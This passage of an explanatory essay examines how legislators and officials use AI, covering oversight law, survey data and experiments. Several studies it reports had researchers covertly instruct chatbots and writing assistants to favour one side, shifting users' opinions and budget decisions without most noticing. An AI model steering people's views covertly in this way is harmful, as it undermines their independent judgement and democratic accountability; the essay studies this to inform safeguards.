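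The EU's AI Act adds duties of human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that help authorities decide who gets essential benefits and those that help judges research and apply the law. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), and override or stop the system. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like these. The duties require someone to oversee the system but not to make each decision, and they help only if overseers catch mistakes.

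### Why a legislator's position escapes these tests

Suppose the member with the assisted dying bill asks a chatbot how to vote, and votes yes because it recommends that. The German test in section 35a doesn't apply to her, since it covers decisions by administrative authorities and not votes on legislation. If it did apply, it would forbid this, because no rule tells her how to vote and her decision is entirely discretionary. The mental process required in Pintarich would not be much of an obstacle even if it applied to her, because she meant to vote yes and did so, even if she took her conclusion from the chatbot.

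The tests based on a decision's effect don't cover her either, but for a different reason. An assisted dying law may matter more to a dying patient than any loan, but it is a general rule and not a decision about him, so Article 22 does not apply to her vote. It would probably not apply to the closure of the maternity unit either, although the closure would affect every pregnant woman in the town. The letter about the hospice bed is closer to being covered, because it contains a named man's health details and data protection law governs what her office does with it. But she can't grant him the bed, so a model's ranking of his letter at number 340 is probably not a significant decision about him in the legal sense. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems meant to influence how people vote in elections and referendums, but not tools that help a legislator make up her mind.

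Even if one of these tests did fit, a court could seldom apply it. In Britain, the Bill of Rights of 1689 stops courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament. The US Constitution gives members of Congress a similar protection, and in 2021 a federal appeals court relied on it to dismiss a challenge to proxy voting in the House. This protection is valuable because a judge who could ask whether a member had really thought about her vote could also throw out laws that passed because members obeyed the whip. A government could also use that power to harass its opponents.

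The lack of a legal ban is therefore weak evidence that legislators may properly let AI choose their positions. It mostly shows that courts are the wrong place to enforce a limit. In most countries, a legislator who lets AI choose her position breaks no law. Only her colleagues, through the chamber's rules, or her voters, if they find out, can hold her to account.

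## Experiments on whether a person who approves AI output is still deciding

Most laws on automated decisions let AI prepare a decision as long as a person has the final say. In practice, the person often only signs off on a text or decision that an AI system prepared. The health minister signed off on closing the coastal maternity unit after reading one line, so a sign-off doesn't prove that anyone considered the decision.

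Researchers can test indirectly whether people who approve AI output are still deciding by giving them a bad recommendation and seeing whether they reject it. They can also give similar groups of people AI systems biased in opposite directions and compare the groups' choices. If each group's choices shift toward its system's bias, the AI has determined part of the decision, even though a person made every choice.

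### What oversight rules assume

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) examines 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of the algorithms governments use. More than half are laws or proposed laws. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State lets its agencies use facial recognition in some cases, but only if important decisions get "meaningful human review".

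The documents rarely cited evidence that people can check an algorithm's output effectively. Green compared the documents with research on how people work with algorithms, and concluded that the vast majority of that research suggests people can't do this reliably. He also thought the rules could make things worse, because an agency can justify a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who checks its output, and then blame that official, who may be quite junior, when a mistake gets through.

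Overseers can also fail by rejecting good advice, as most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did when they overrode an algorithm. Green would therefore require an agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before it uses an algorithm.

He was mostly concerned with decisions about individuals, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. An official who checks an AI's prediction in such a case can turn out to be right or wrong. The member deciding on assisted dying has no correct answer to compare a model's recommendation with, so we learn more about her situation from experiments that vary which side the AI favors than from experiments that count errors.

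### Accepting output unchecked

A person can stop deciding simply by accepting whatever the system produces. AlgorithmWatch quotes a definition of automation bias that covers two kinds of error. An official may act on a wrong finding from the system despite evidence against it, or overlook a problem because she assumes the system would have caught it.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands that complicate this story, each with between 605 and 1,345 participants. In the first, people assessed teachers using a prediction of their performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The first group did not follow the prediction more often than the second, as would be expected if people trust machines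 too much. Participants tended to override the algorithm when the evidence went against it.

The second experiment had the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a minority that faces negative stereotypes. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

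The third and largest experiment tested civil servants, who showed no automation bias either and did not follow the stereotype. They may have been unusually alert, because the Dutch government had just been through a scandal over discrimination in its childcare benefit fraud investigations, in which an algorithm played a part.

These results suggest that people check selectively. A reviewer may catch mistakes that surprise her but let through those she would have made herself. If the member already leans against the assisted dying bill, she may well question a briefing that makes it sound safe but accept one that makes it sound dangerous.

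Checking was also easy in the experiments, because participants had the contradicting evidence in front of them. The member with fifty fisheries amendments would have to find it herself. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports earlier findings that complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely more on automated advice, while having to account for their decisions to others makes them rely on it less. The effect of accountability is encouraging for a vote she will have to defend at a public meeting, but not for an amendment nobody will ask her about.

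The paper's own evidence comes from a child welfare hotline where a software fault sometimes caused staff to see the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong. They had their own information about each call, but the member has no such information about fisheries.

### Starting from a draft

A draft can influence even someone who reads it carefully. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, built on the early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Without telling them, the researchers had set one group's assistant to argue that social media is good for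 society and the other group's to argue that it is bad.

People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as people who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Those who finished in under 160 seconds were influenced the most, but even those who spent four to six minutes wrote posts that tended to favour the assistant's position.

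Their opinions shifted too. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Most users did not realise that the assistant was biased. Even among users who held the opposite view, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in Science Advances in March 2026. The topics were more political this time, and included the death penalty, standardised testing in education and votes for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' views again moved towards the assistant's, and most were again unaware of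 its bias.

The new experiments also compared the assistant's suggestions with ready-made arguments that people only read. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had the stronger effect. The researchers think this is because people who use the suggestions are in effect writing the biased view themselves, and psychologists have long known that stating a view can change what a person believes.

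This is a problem for the idea that a member makes a position her own by thinking it through. Suppose she is undecided about assisted dying, writes a speech on it with an AI assistant that leans in favour, and ends up supporting it. She did much of the writing and sincerely believes the result. But an assistant that leaned the other way might have led her to oppose it, and she would probably not have noticed its influence.

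The researchers deliberately used assistants with strong leanings and measured opinions soon after people finished writing. Jakesch and colleagues also chose a subject on which few people have entrenched views. A member who has campaigned on assisted dying for ten years would presumably change her opinion on it less. The fisheries bill, on which she starts with no view, is closer to the conditions of the experiment.

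### A mayor's budget

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to an officeholder's work. In it, 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, acted as a city mayor dividing leftover money between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Each participant proposed a division, sent it to a chatbot for comment, discussed it, and then made a final choice. Participants were randomly assigned one of three versions of the chatbot, all running on GPT-3.5: a neutral one, one instructed to take liberal positions, or one instructed to take conservative positions. Nobody told them that the chatbot might be biased.

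Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. The city's needs were the same in every group, and a typical conversation lasted about five messages.

Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or repetition, between the biased chatbots and the neutral one. But the conservative chatbot talked more about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one talked about vulnerable residents and a more equal society. Each of these points may be fair by itself, but a person can hear several true points about one concern and very little about another.

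These mayors were still deciding in the ordinary sense. They had their own budget, could ignore the chatbot, and made the final choice. Nearly half asked for its opinion. But several points of the budget depended on which chatbot they happened to get, and a mayor who had to defend the cut to education could not have given that as a reason.

A real mayor would probably be swayed less than the participants, because she has a finance director, a party and an electorate, and they had nobody to answer to. The researchers also used one old model and told it to take sides. But a real mayor may consult a chatbot every day, and a single session can't show whether small shifts add up. The Dutch civil servants are the only officials in these controlled experiments, which included no sitting legislators.

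### Seeing only what the summary includes

A legislator who misses part of a debate may read an AI summary instead. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested what such summaries leave out. Five language models wrote 2,000 summaries of 50 European Parliament debates. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the result with the original speech.

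They needed this method because the usual scores for summaries don't measure whether opinions are matched to the right speakers. In a made-up debate about spending money on doughnuts, a summary that swapped the opinions of the speakers for and against scored 0.72 on a standard measure, while an accurate paraphrase scored only 0.62.

The summaries generally represented people who spoke in the middle of a debate least well. Two small models left many of them out entirely, while GPT-5 treated speakers most evenly. The models also represented speakers of less widely used languages less well, even when working from an official English translation. Most of the models covered speeches from left-of-centre parties more fully than others, and the difference came mainly from omission rather than distortion. Checking each sentence of a summary against the record would not reveal these omissions.

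Asking the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce the effect of speaking order, but the effect shrank when each model summarised every speech separately, under headings such as the speaker's position and proposals, before combining the results. Speakers from the middle of the debate were then treated much more fairly, but the gaps between languages and parties remained. In one small model, the gap between parties became measurable only after this change, because the model had previously left out too many people from every party.

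The debates date from 2005 and 2006, and newer models probably leave out less than the ones tested. Cunningham and colleagues also measured only the summaries, not readers' later decisions. But the mayors' budgets changed when the chatbot stressed some considerations over others, so a missing argument would probably have some effect too.

### Which way the models lean

In these writing and budget experiments, researchers told the AI which side to take. Ordinary models have leanings too, though they are weaker and harder to describe. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six models just before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals, most of them from popular online guides that match voters with parties, with 77 writing tasks such as speeches, press releases and policy briefs. They made each request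 in three versions, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea, and collected 148,302 responses. Another model then rated how far each text supported the proposal, and the researchers compared the ratings for the neutral requests with the eight parliamentary parties' positions.

All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party, but none of the gaps between parties was statistically significant. Bruinsma said in Dagens PS's *Forskare* (2026) that the models tend to be near the middle of Swedish politics and can't be said to support any party. An American study with a similar design found that every model it tested was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, so the result depends partly on the country's parties.

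A legislator can't learn much about a model's advice on a migration bill from its average score across 107 proposals, because the average can hide a strong lean on any one of them. Grok mostly supported making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five models were close to neutral on average. Grok also tended to oppose a third legal gender, which the others tended to support.

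The wording of the request made a large difference. When the researchers asked for a text against a proposal, every model wrote one at least 97% of the time. When they gave no direction, GPT usually wrote something balanced, but Grok and DeepSeek often wrote only in favour. No model answered these neutral requests with a text mostly against any of the 107 proposals, partly because some of the requests, such as one for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, invite agreement. Officials make requests like that too. A councillor who asks for a speech on a proposal may get one in favour of it, which helps whoever put it on the agenda, whatever their party.

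The answer can also depend on who is supposed to read it. AlgorithmWatch ran small tests with prompts that officials might write. In one, replacing a politician from Germany's centre-left party with one from its centre-right party reversed the model's answer about which policy the evidence best supported, even though the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. Similar changes had no such effect, which makes the problem hard to predict. Some official guidance advises staff to mention the minister they are briefing, so a model could present a minister's own opinions to her as findings from the evidence.

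Bruinsma and colleagues had not finished checking the automatic ratings against human ones. They also sent each request on its own, whereas a regular user's chatbot may draw on earlier conversations. They did not study whether the texts changed anyone's mind. The experiments with biased assistants show that a strong bias can change people's minds, but it is still uncertain how much the milder biases of ordinary models matter.

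### Losing practice

Someone who always starts with the AI's answer may also get worse at working without it. If a member relies on a model every week for years to pick out the six amendments that matter, she may lose the ability to pick them out herself and to tell when the model has chosen the wrong ones. A member who had the tool from her first day might never develop that ability.

If officials become less competent at checking an AI system as they get used to it, every rule that relies on a human check would be weaker. But there is less evidence for this mechanism in public office than for any other discussed here. The experiments on writing and budgets measured people soon after a task, and a skill takes months or years to fade. Measuring the loss would also require a way to score political judgment, and researchers have not agreed on one.

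### Safeguards that researchers have tried

Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested the easiest remedy, which is to warn people about the assistant's bias. They told some participants before they wrote and others afterwards, and neither warning reduced the shift in participants' views. Williams-Ceci was surprised, because both methods can protect people against misinformation, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

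Spotting the bias without help did not seem to protect people either. In Fisher and colleagues' study, about 54% of the participants given a biased chatbot recognised the bias, and they moved about as much as those who didn't. This evidence is weaker, since the sample was small and the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice the bias. Participants who said they knew more than most about AI moved somewhat less on a few measures. Training might therefore help, but these participants may also have differed from the others in many other ways.

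Making people decide before they see the AI's answer looks more promising. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) cites the best-known test, a 2021 paper called *To Trust or to Think*, in which 199 people chose ingredients to make meals healthier with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced people's reliance on bad suggestions more than explanations from the AI did. But people liked the most effective designs least, so a busy office would be tempted to switch them off.

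An AI's answer can still influence people who have already made their own decision. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, saw the answer of a deliberately biased AI system, and could then change their own. They changed it in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, and almost never where it agreed. The mayors in Fisher and colleagues' experiment were also influenced by the chatbot, although they had written down a budget before talking to it.

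A safeguard that stopped all influence would be a bad one anyway, since the member ought to change her mind when a model's output includes a good point. Writing down her view first also lets her see whether it has changed, which she would not know if she had started from the model's draft. If she wrote "six months" before opening the chatbot and now favours twelve, she can ask what changed her mind. If it was a fact about how neurodegenerative diseases progress, she can check it with a doctor and defend it in public. If she can't find an answer, she has a reason to go back to six.

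### Human advisers do this too

None of these influences is unique to AI. The Dutch participants treated an algorithm's prediction much as they treated an expert's. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that Fox News persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican after it launched in 1996.

In local government, the influence of officials may be the larger problem. The New Zealand Initiative's *Smart Support for Councillors*, an opinion piece from a think tank, argues that council staff drive the agenda and control information while councillors fall behind, and it proposes AI tools to help councillors question what staff give them. The experiments don't refute this. If a part-time councillor refuses all AI, the staff's paper will still shape her decision about the bridge and the school roof. A model that finds a gap in that paper could give her more control over the decision, even if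 the model is itself biased.

But AI may be a stronger influence than a person. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants read that it came from a bank with a stake in their choice. Human advisers paid to promote a fund also swayed people, but significantly less. This was a single experiment about investments, and people may be harder to sway on political questions. Still, it is some evidence that a chatbot can influence people more than a human aide can, and further evidence that disclosing an interest is not enough.

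Aides also differ from one office to the next, while models vary less than the number of brands suggests. In the Swedish study, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions across the 107 proposals, although four companies in three countries had built them. If the member wants a second opinion on her assisted dying briefing, she will probably learn more from a colleague who opposes the bill than from a second chatbot.

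## Where the public draws the line

Researchers have begun to ask constituents how much of their representative's work they would let her hand over to AI. Constituents can answer this even though they can't see how far a chatbot has shaped her position on an issue such as assisted dying.

### Helping MPs and deciding for them

In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) asked about assistance and delegation separately. In November 2024 they surveyed people online in the UK and Japan about uses of AI in politics over the next few years. Respondents rated their support from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely") for uses including "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". The surveys also covered simple and complex work in public administration, which Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara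 (2026) analysed in *Support for AI in Public Administration*.

| Use of AI | UK average | Japan average |
|---|---|---|
| Simple routine tasks in public administration | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| Complex tasks in public administration | 2.23 | 2.75 |
| Supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

The averages for the two political uses come from 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan, and those for administration come from 987 and 2,157. Only one of the eight averages is above the midpoint of the scale. Nearly four in five British respondents gave the lowest possible score to AI deciding in place of politicians. Almost half gave that score to AI that only helps MPs, even though they were told that the help would lead to better decisions.

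This result is striking because most arguments for reserving decisions for humans leave plenty of room for AI to help. But it is hard to know what these people were rejecting, since one person could have pictured a tool that searches old debates and another a chatbot telling MPs how to vote. Pickering and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were general and that more specific scenarios might have produced different results. They also excluded anyone who answered "don't know" or skipped a question needed for the analysis, which removed about a quarter of the British sample and a fifth of the Japanese one.

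Japanese respondents distinguished much less than UK respondents between AI helping and AI deciding in politics. Their average ratings for the two uses were 0.27 points apart on a five-point scale, compared with 0.72 in the UK. The difference between the countries may partly reflect how people in each use the scale, but it suggests that the line between assistance and delegation matters more in some countries than in others.

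British graduates were more favourable than other people to AI that helps MPs and less favourable to AI that replaces them, so they seem to draw this line more sharply. In both countries, support for every use was higher among people who thought AI had many benefits and lower among people who feared it.

British respondents also gave AI that performs complex administrative tasks about the same score as AI that only helps MPs. If they cared only about who makes the decision, the AI that helps MPs should have scored higher. They may be more protective of politics than of administration, whatever the AI's role.

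### Benefit claims, building permits and new policies

An American study found a similar pattern. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), 589 people each rated 12 uses of AI from a list of 100, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Using AI to determine who is eligible for government benefits averaged 3.59. Allowing AI to draft new political policies averaged 2.62, even though politicians can reject a draft. Deciding asylum cases averaged 2.42, and setting criminal sentences without human review averaged 1.85. Only about 70 people rated each use, so small differences mean little, but the gap of almost a point between benefits and policy drafts is probably too large to be chance.

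Participants also ticked the qualities they thought each use of AI had. Similar shares said AI reduced accountability, 65% for drafting policies and 60% for deciding on benefits. But 51% thought that using AI to decide on benefits helped someone, compared with 29% for drafting policies, and more people thought that using it for drafting was risky and dishonest.

Across the study as a whole, people still found an organisation's use of AI less acceptable the more it seemed to reduce accountability, even after Eriksson and colleagues allowed for risk, benefit, dishonesty and unnaturalness. They found no such pattern for personal uses, such as choosing a home. So people seem to want someone to answer for what an institution does with AI, as the argument from public defence would suggest, but to worry less about this when individuals use it for themselves.

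Danes also accept AI more for some tasks than for others. According to the University of Southern Denmark's *Danes' support for AI in their interactions with the public sector*, a third would let AI decide on the spot whether they could have a building permit, while a fifth would use it for a medical diagnosis. Simple building permits are among the first decisions that Bavaria's government wants to automate, but if Bavarians resemble Danes, most may not support even that.

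Most survey answers are first reactions, but participants in a Deliberative Poll learn about a subject and discuss it before giving their views. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* used this method to study AI in public services. Eriksson and colleagues cite its finding that people viewed AI more favourably for getting people into work or settling refugees than for parole. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and likewise concluded that acceptance depends on the sector as well as on how well the technology works. A single figure for "support for AI in government" is therefore a poor guide to public opinion on any particular decision.

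### Giving AI a quarter of the weight

Some results suggest much more public support for AI. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) cites a study in which over 60% of people approved of giving AI 25% of the weight in decisions and politicians 75%. The source appears to be *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen, 2024), which reports three studies of people in the UK.

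Their overall findings are close to those of Pickering and colleagues. People wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, experts or citizens, and preferred it to advise them rather than decide by itself. They thought AI could do more to achieve good results than to give citizens a voice or make the process fair. They also considered it better suited to decisions that involve little ideology, so presumably more to scheduling road repairs than to deciding on assisted dying.

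The 60% figure may be higher partly because a quarter of the weight sounds like a limit on AI, with politicians keeping the other three quarters. Asking only whether AI should help MPs sets no such limit, so people may wonder how far the help will go.

It is also unclear what a quarter of the weight would mean in practice. It could mean that ministers should take AI advice somewhat seriously, as many offices already do. It could also mean a quarter of the votes in a parliament, which would make AI very powerful. A bill it supported could pass with the votes of just over a third of the politicians, while a bill it opposed would need more than two thirds. People who approved of the split as a modest role for AI might not approve of giving it that much power.

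### Replacing members of parliament

The most widely reported surveys come from IE University in Spain. In 2019 it announced that one in four Europeans would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country, under the headline *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*. The survey report, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020), describes these people as "somewhat or totally in favor" of letting AI make such decisions. This is a weaker claim, because someone can be somewhat in favour of letting AI make important decisions about electricity supply without preferring it to politicians.

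Two years later the university published *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*. According to NBC Washington, it had asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving their seats to an AI with access to people's data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour, as were 75% of people in China, while 60% of Americans were against.

This question combines two proposals. Someone who thinks parliament has too many members might say yes mainly to get rid of some, and that answer would count as support for AI. The remaining MPs could also still outvote the AI, so removing some members isn't the same as replacing parliament.

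Individual countries also differ widely from the European average. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that 69% of people in the UK opposed the idea, as did 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany. With about 250 respondents per country on average, the Dutch and German figures are too close to half to show a clear majority. The British figure does show one, and it fits the later finding that most British people reject AI deciding for politicians. For the UK, at least, the survey results are much more consistent than the headlines suggest.

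Both IE surveys are also older than ChatGPT, so few respondents had ever used a language model, and answers from 2021 are a poor guide to opinion now. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares a survey of the Swiss population from before ChatGPT's launch (1,514 people) with one from after it (1,488 people). Acceptance of AI fell between the two surveys, and more people wanted humans to oversee its decisions, though the comparison can't show that ChatGPT caused the change. Eriksson and colleagues found that Americans with more experience of AI were more accepting of it, but people who like AI are also more likely to use it.

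An election tests support for AI in government differently from a survey, because voters have to live with the result and survey respondents don't. Gudiño and colleagues mention an "AI mayor" campaign in Tama City, Japan, for which support fell in later elections. Candidates lose support for many reasons, though, so one campaign proves little.

### Distrust of politicians

The director of the IE University centre behind the 2019 survey said that support for AI probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021) reports that the centre's academic director attributed this support to a decades-long decline in belief in democracy.

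Pickering and colleagues' findings suggest that this is not the main reason, since they did not find the most support for replacing politicians with AI among the people who trust government least. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were more supportive both of AI that helps politicians and of AI that decides for them. In the UK, trust was linked to support for AI that helps politicians but had no clear link to support for AI that decides for them. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* similarly reports that people who are confident that public bodies handle data well are more optimistic about those bodies' use of AI. Pickering and colleagues also cite work by the political scientist Pascal König in which people with populist views tended to be sceptical of AI in politics.

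This makes sense if people think about who would run the AI. Government officials would have to buy the system, choose its instructions and decide when to follow it, and a person who distrusts the government has no reason to think they will do this honestly. Someone else might distrust politicians so much that any alternative looks better. If Britain has many people of each kind, their answers could cancel out and leave no overall connection between trust and support for replacing MPs.

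The IE question may have attracted the second group by offering to cut the number of MPs. Researchers could test this by randomly giving similar people one of two versions of the question, one that mentions removing politicians and one that mentions only AI. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that results in this field depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. All three differ between the IE surveys and the later ones.

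### Replies to constituents

People's views on AI in general may also differ from how they react when a politician uses it to write to them. Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch published an early test of this in 2023. In their first experiment, described in The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023), participants read several replies from a legislator to a constituent and rated how trustworthy the legislator seemed. A person had written some replies with AI support, and AI had written others, either alone or under close human oversight. For comparison, participants also saw either an ordinary reply by a person or a standard form letter. The researchers told some participants which replies involved AI and left others to guess.

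Replies written with AI earned more trust than form letters, especially if a person had been involved. An AI draft that addresses what the constituent wrote can therefore be better than a form letter. That matters for the woman who wrote about assisted dying and her husband's hospice bed, because a busy office might otherwise send her only the standard paragraph on the bill.

But the letters in the experiment were about a legislator the participants did not know, and none involved a dying husband. A good letter from AI might also create undeserved trust. The woman might trust her MP more because of a thoughtful letter that the MP never read, and the GovLab points out that better replies do not show that politicians are listening more closely.

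Kreps and Jakesch used GPT-3, an early model, and their second experiment compared good replies with irrelevant ones. Poor output was a serious worry then. *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023), on tools for writing legislators' replies, cites evidence that repetitive text from a model can erode constituents' trust in their representatives. Current models rarely have that problem, so the research on poor output is mostly of historical interest.

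Whether to tell the constituent is a harder question. According to Stanford HAI's summary of a talk by Kreps, her experiments suggest that it is important to disclose the use of AI and to keep a person accountable. But in later research outside politics, Schilke reports that people who disclose their use of AI may be trusted less. An MP who adds "drafted with AI" to the hospice letter may therefore lose some of the woman's trust, while one who says nothing risks a worse reaction if she finds out. It would be useful to repeat the 2023 experiment with current models and real constituents, who now have much more experience of AI-written text.

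### What legislators think

Much less is known about where politicians would draw the line. Around 2023, YouGov polled over 100 British MPs for Appraise, a network of AI policy professionals. Carter, in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?*, reports that 57% were comfortable with AI filtering emails for spam or fraud. Only 30% were comfortable with it making decisions about harmful online content, and 38% were uncomfortable. Almost half (46%) were uncomfortable with AI deciding credit scores and insurance premiums. Overall, 44% were more optimistic than pessimistic about AI, and 27% were more pessimistic than optimistic.

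Like the public, these MPs were more comfortable with AI doing routine sorting than making decisions about people. But the reported questions were about other people's uses of AI, so they don't show whether an MP would let a model rank her constituents' letters, write her speech or tell her how to vote on an amendment.

The same is true of American local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) uses surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which officials estimated how likely their local government was to make decisions about AI in the next few years and said whether they felt prepared. These questions concern policy on AI rather than the use of AI for advice.

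Pickering and colleagues also complain that there is little systematic data on what MPs think of AI and how they use it. This matters because legislators write the rules of their own chambers, and courts can seldom step in. For decades, Dutch interviewers asked MPs whether they followed their own judgment or their voters' views. They could add a question about whether MPs follow an AI model's recommendations.

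### When public opinion should count

The surveys are good evidence of what people will accept, and institutions have practical reasons to care about that. Pickering and colleagues cite the exam-grading algorithm that the British government withdrew after a public outcry. A parliament that lets AI make a decision might save time at first but lose the public's confidence in the result.

Public opinion also matters to the argument from representation, which depends on what voters thought they were choosing. Nearly four in five people in the survey rejected outright the idea of an MP letting a model decide how to vote, so a British MP who did this without announcing it before the election could hardly claim that constituents expected it.

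The argument that someone must defend a decision in public depends far less on surveys. Even if 80% of the country were happy for software to decide which maternity unit to close, residents of the coastal town would still be entitled to ask someone why.

Unpopularity also doesn't show that a use of AI is wrong. Almost half of the British respondents gave the lowest score to AI helping MPs, but that alone is no reason for an MP to read fifty fisheries amendments without help and risk missing the one that would close a port. If respondents fear that she will stop thinking for herself, she can show how she reached her position. If they think AI gets the facts wrong, she can check whether it does. But she can't learn which concern they had from a survey that records only a score from 1 to 5.

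## What officeholders have been found doing with AI

Officeholders seldom say when they have used AI, so most of the evidence comes from traces in their published texts. Researchers and newspapers have run detection software on thousands of motions, statements and speeches to estimate how much of the text a language model wrote. Individual cases add detail, but they usually became public because something went wrong or because the officeholder chose to talk about it.

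### Teaching software to recognise AI text

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) studied Swedish motions, in which members of parliament make proposals to the chamber, and British written statements, which ministers use to inform Parliament without giving a speech. They call both kinds of document "motions", but the difference matters because civil servants draft much of what British ministers publish.

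To get human and AI writing on the same subjects, the researchers first took 1,400 texts in each language from 2014 to 2020, before the public had chatbots, and had a Gemini model summarise each one. In a new session, a model then wrote a full text from each summary. Gemini wrote all the Swedish versions, and Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote half of the British ones.

Their classifier gives a weight to each word, and each pair of neighbouring words, that occurs often enough in these texts. The starting weight is (a − h)/(a + h), where a and h are the number of times the word or pair appears in the AI texts and the human texts. A word that appears 30 times in AI texts and 10 times in human texts starts at 0.5, and a word that only people used starts at −1. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. The classifier labels a new text as AI-generated if the weights of its words and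 pairs, plus a constant, add up to zero or more.

No single word determines the result. Replacing "United Kingdom" with "UK", which is more typical of people than of the models, lowered a sample passage's score only from 13.6 to 8.8. Replacing several more words with synonyms brought it down to 2.9, which still counts as AI. Gemini did get the score just below zero, but its rewrite was much shorter.

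The classifier correctly labelled 95% of English paragraphs and 97% of Swedish paragraphs that it was not trained on. It wrongly flagged about 6% of the human-written paragraphs in English and 4% in Swedish, far too many to accuse anyone over a single paragraph. Suvanto and colleagues therefore judged each document as a whole, covering 4,209 British statements and 13,565 Swedish motions from 2021 to April 2026. They separately counted documents with at least one paragraph that the classifier labelled as AI with high confidence.

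| Britain | Whole text | At least one paragraph | Sweden | Whole text | At least one paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% | | | |
| 2022 | 0.1% | 3.5% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 0.1% | 4.4% | 2022–23 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 2024 | 0.3% | 6.1% | 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 0.2% | 8.1% | 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2026 (to April) | 2.1% | 15.5% | 2025–26 (to April) | 6.5% | 9.4% |

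The first row for each country checks the method, because those texts are older than ChatGPT and any AI detected in them is a false alarm. Judging whole texts produced one false alarm per country. Judging paragraphs produced more, so perhaps 13 of the 15.5 percentage points for Britain in 2026 are real. The British jump to 2.1% in whole texts rests on only five or six statements, assuming the average rate of about 66 a month over four months.

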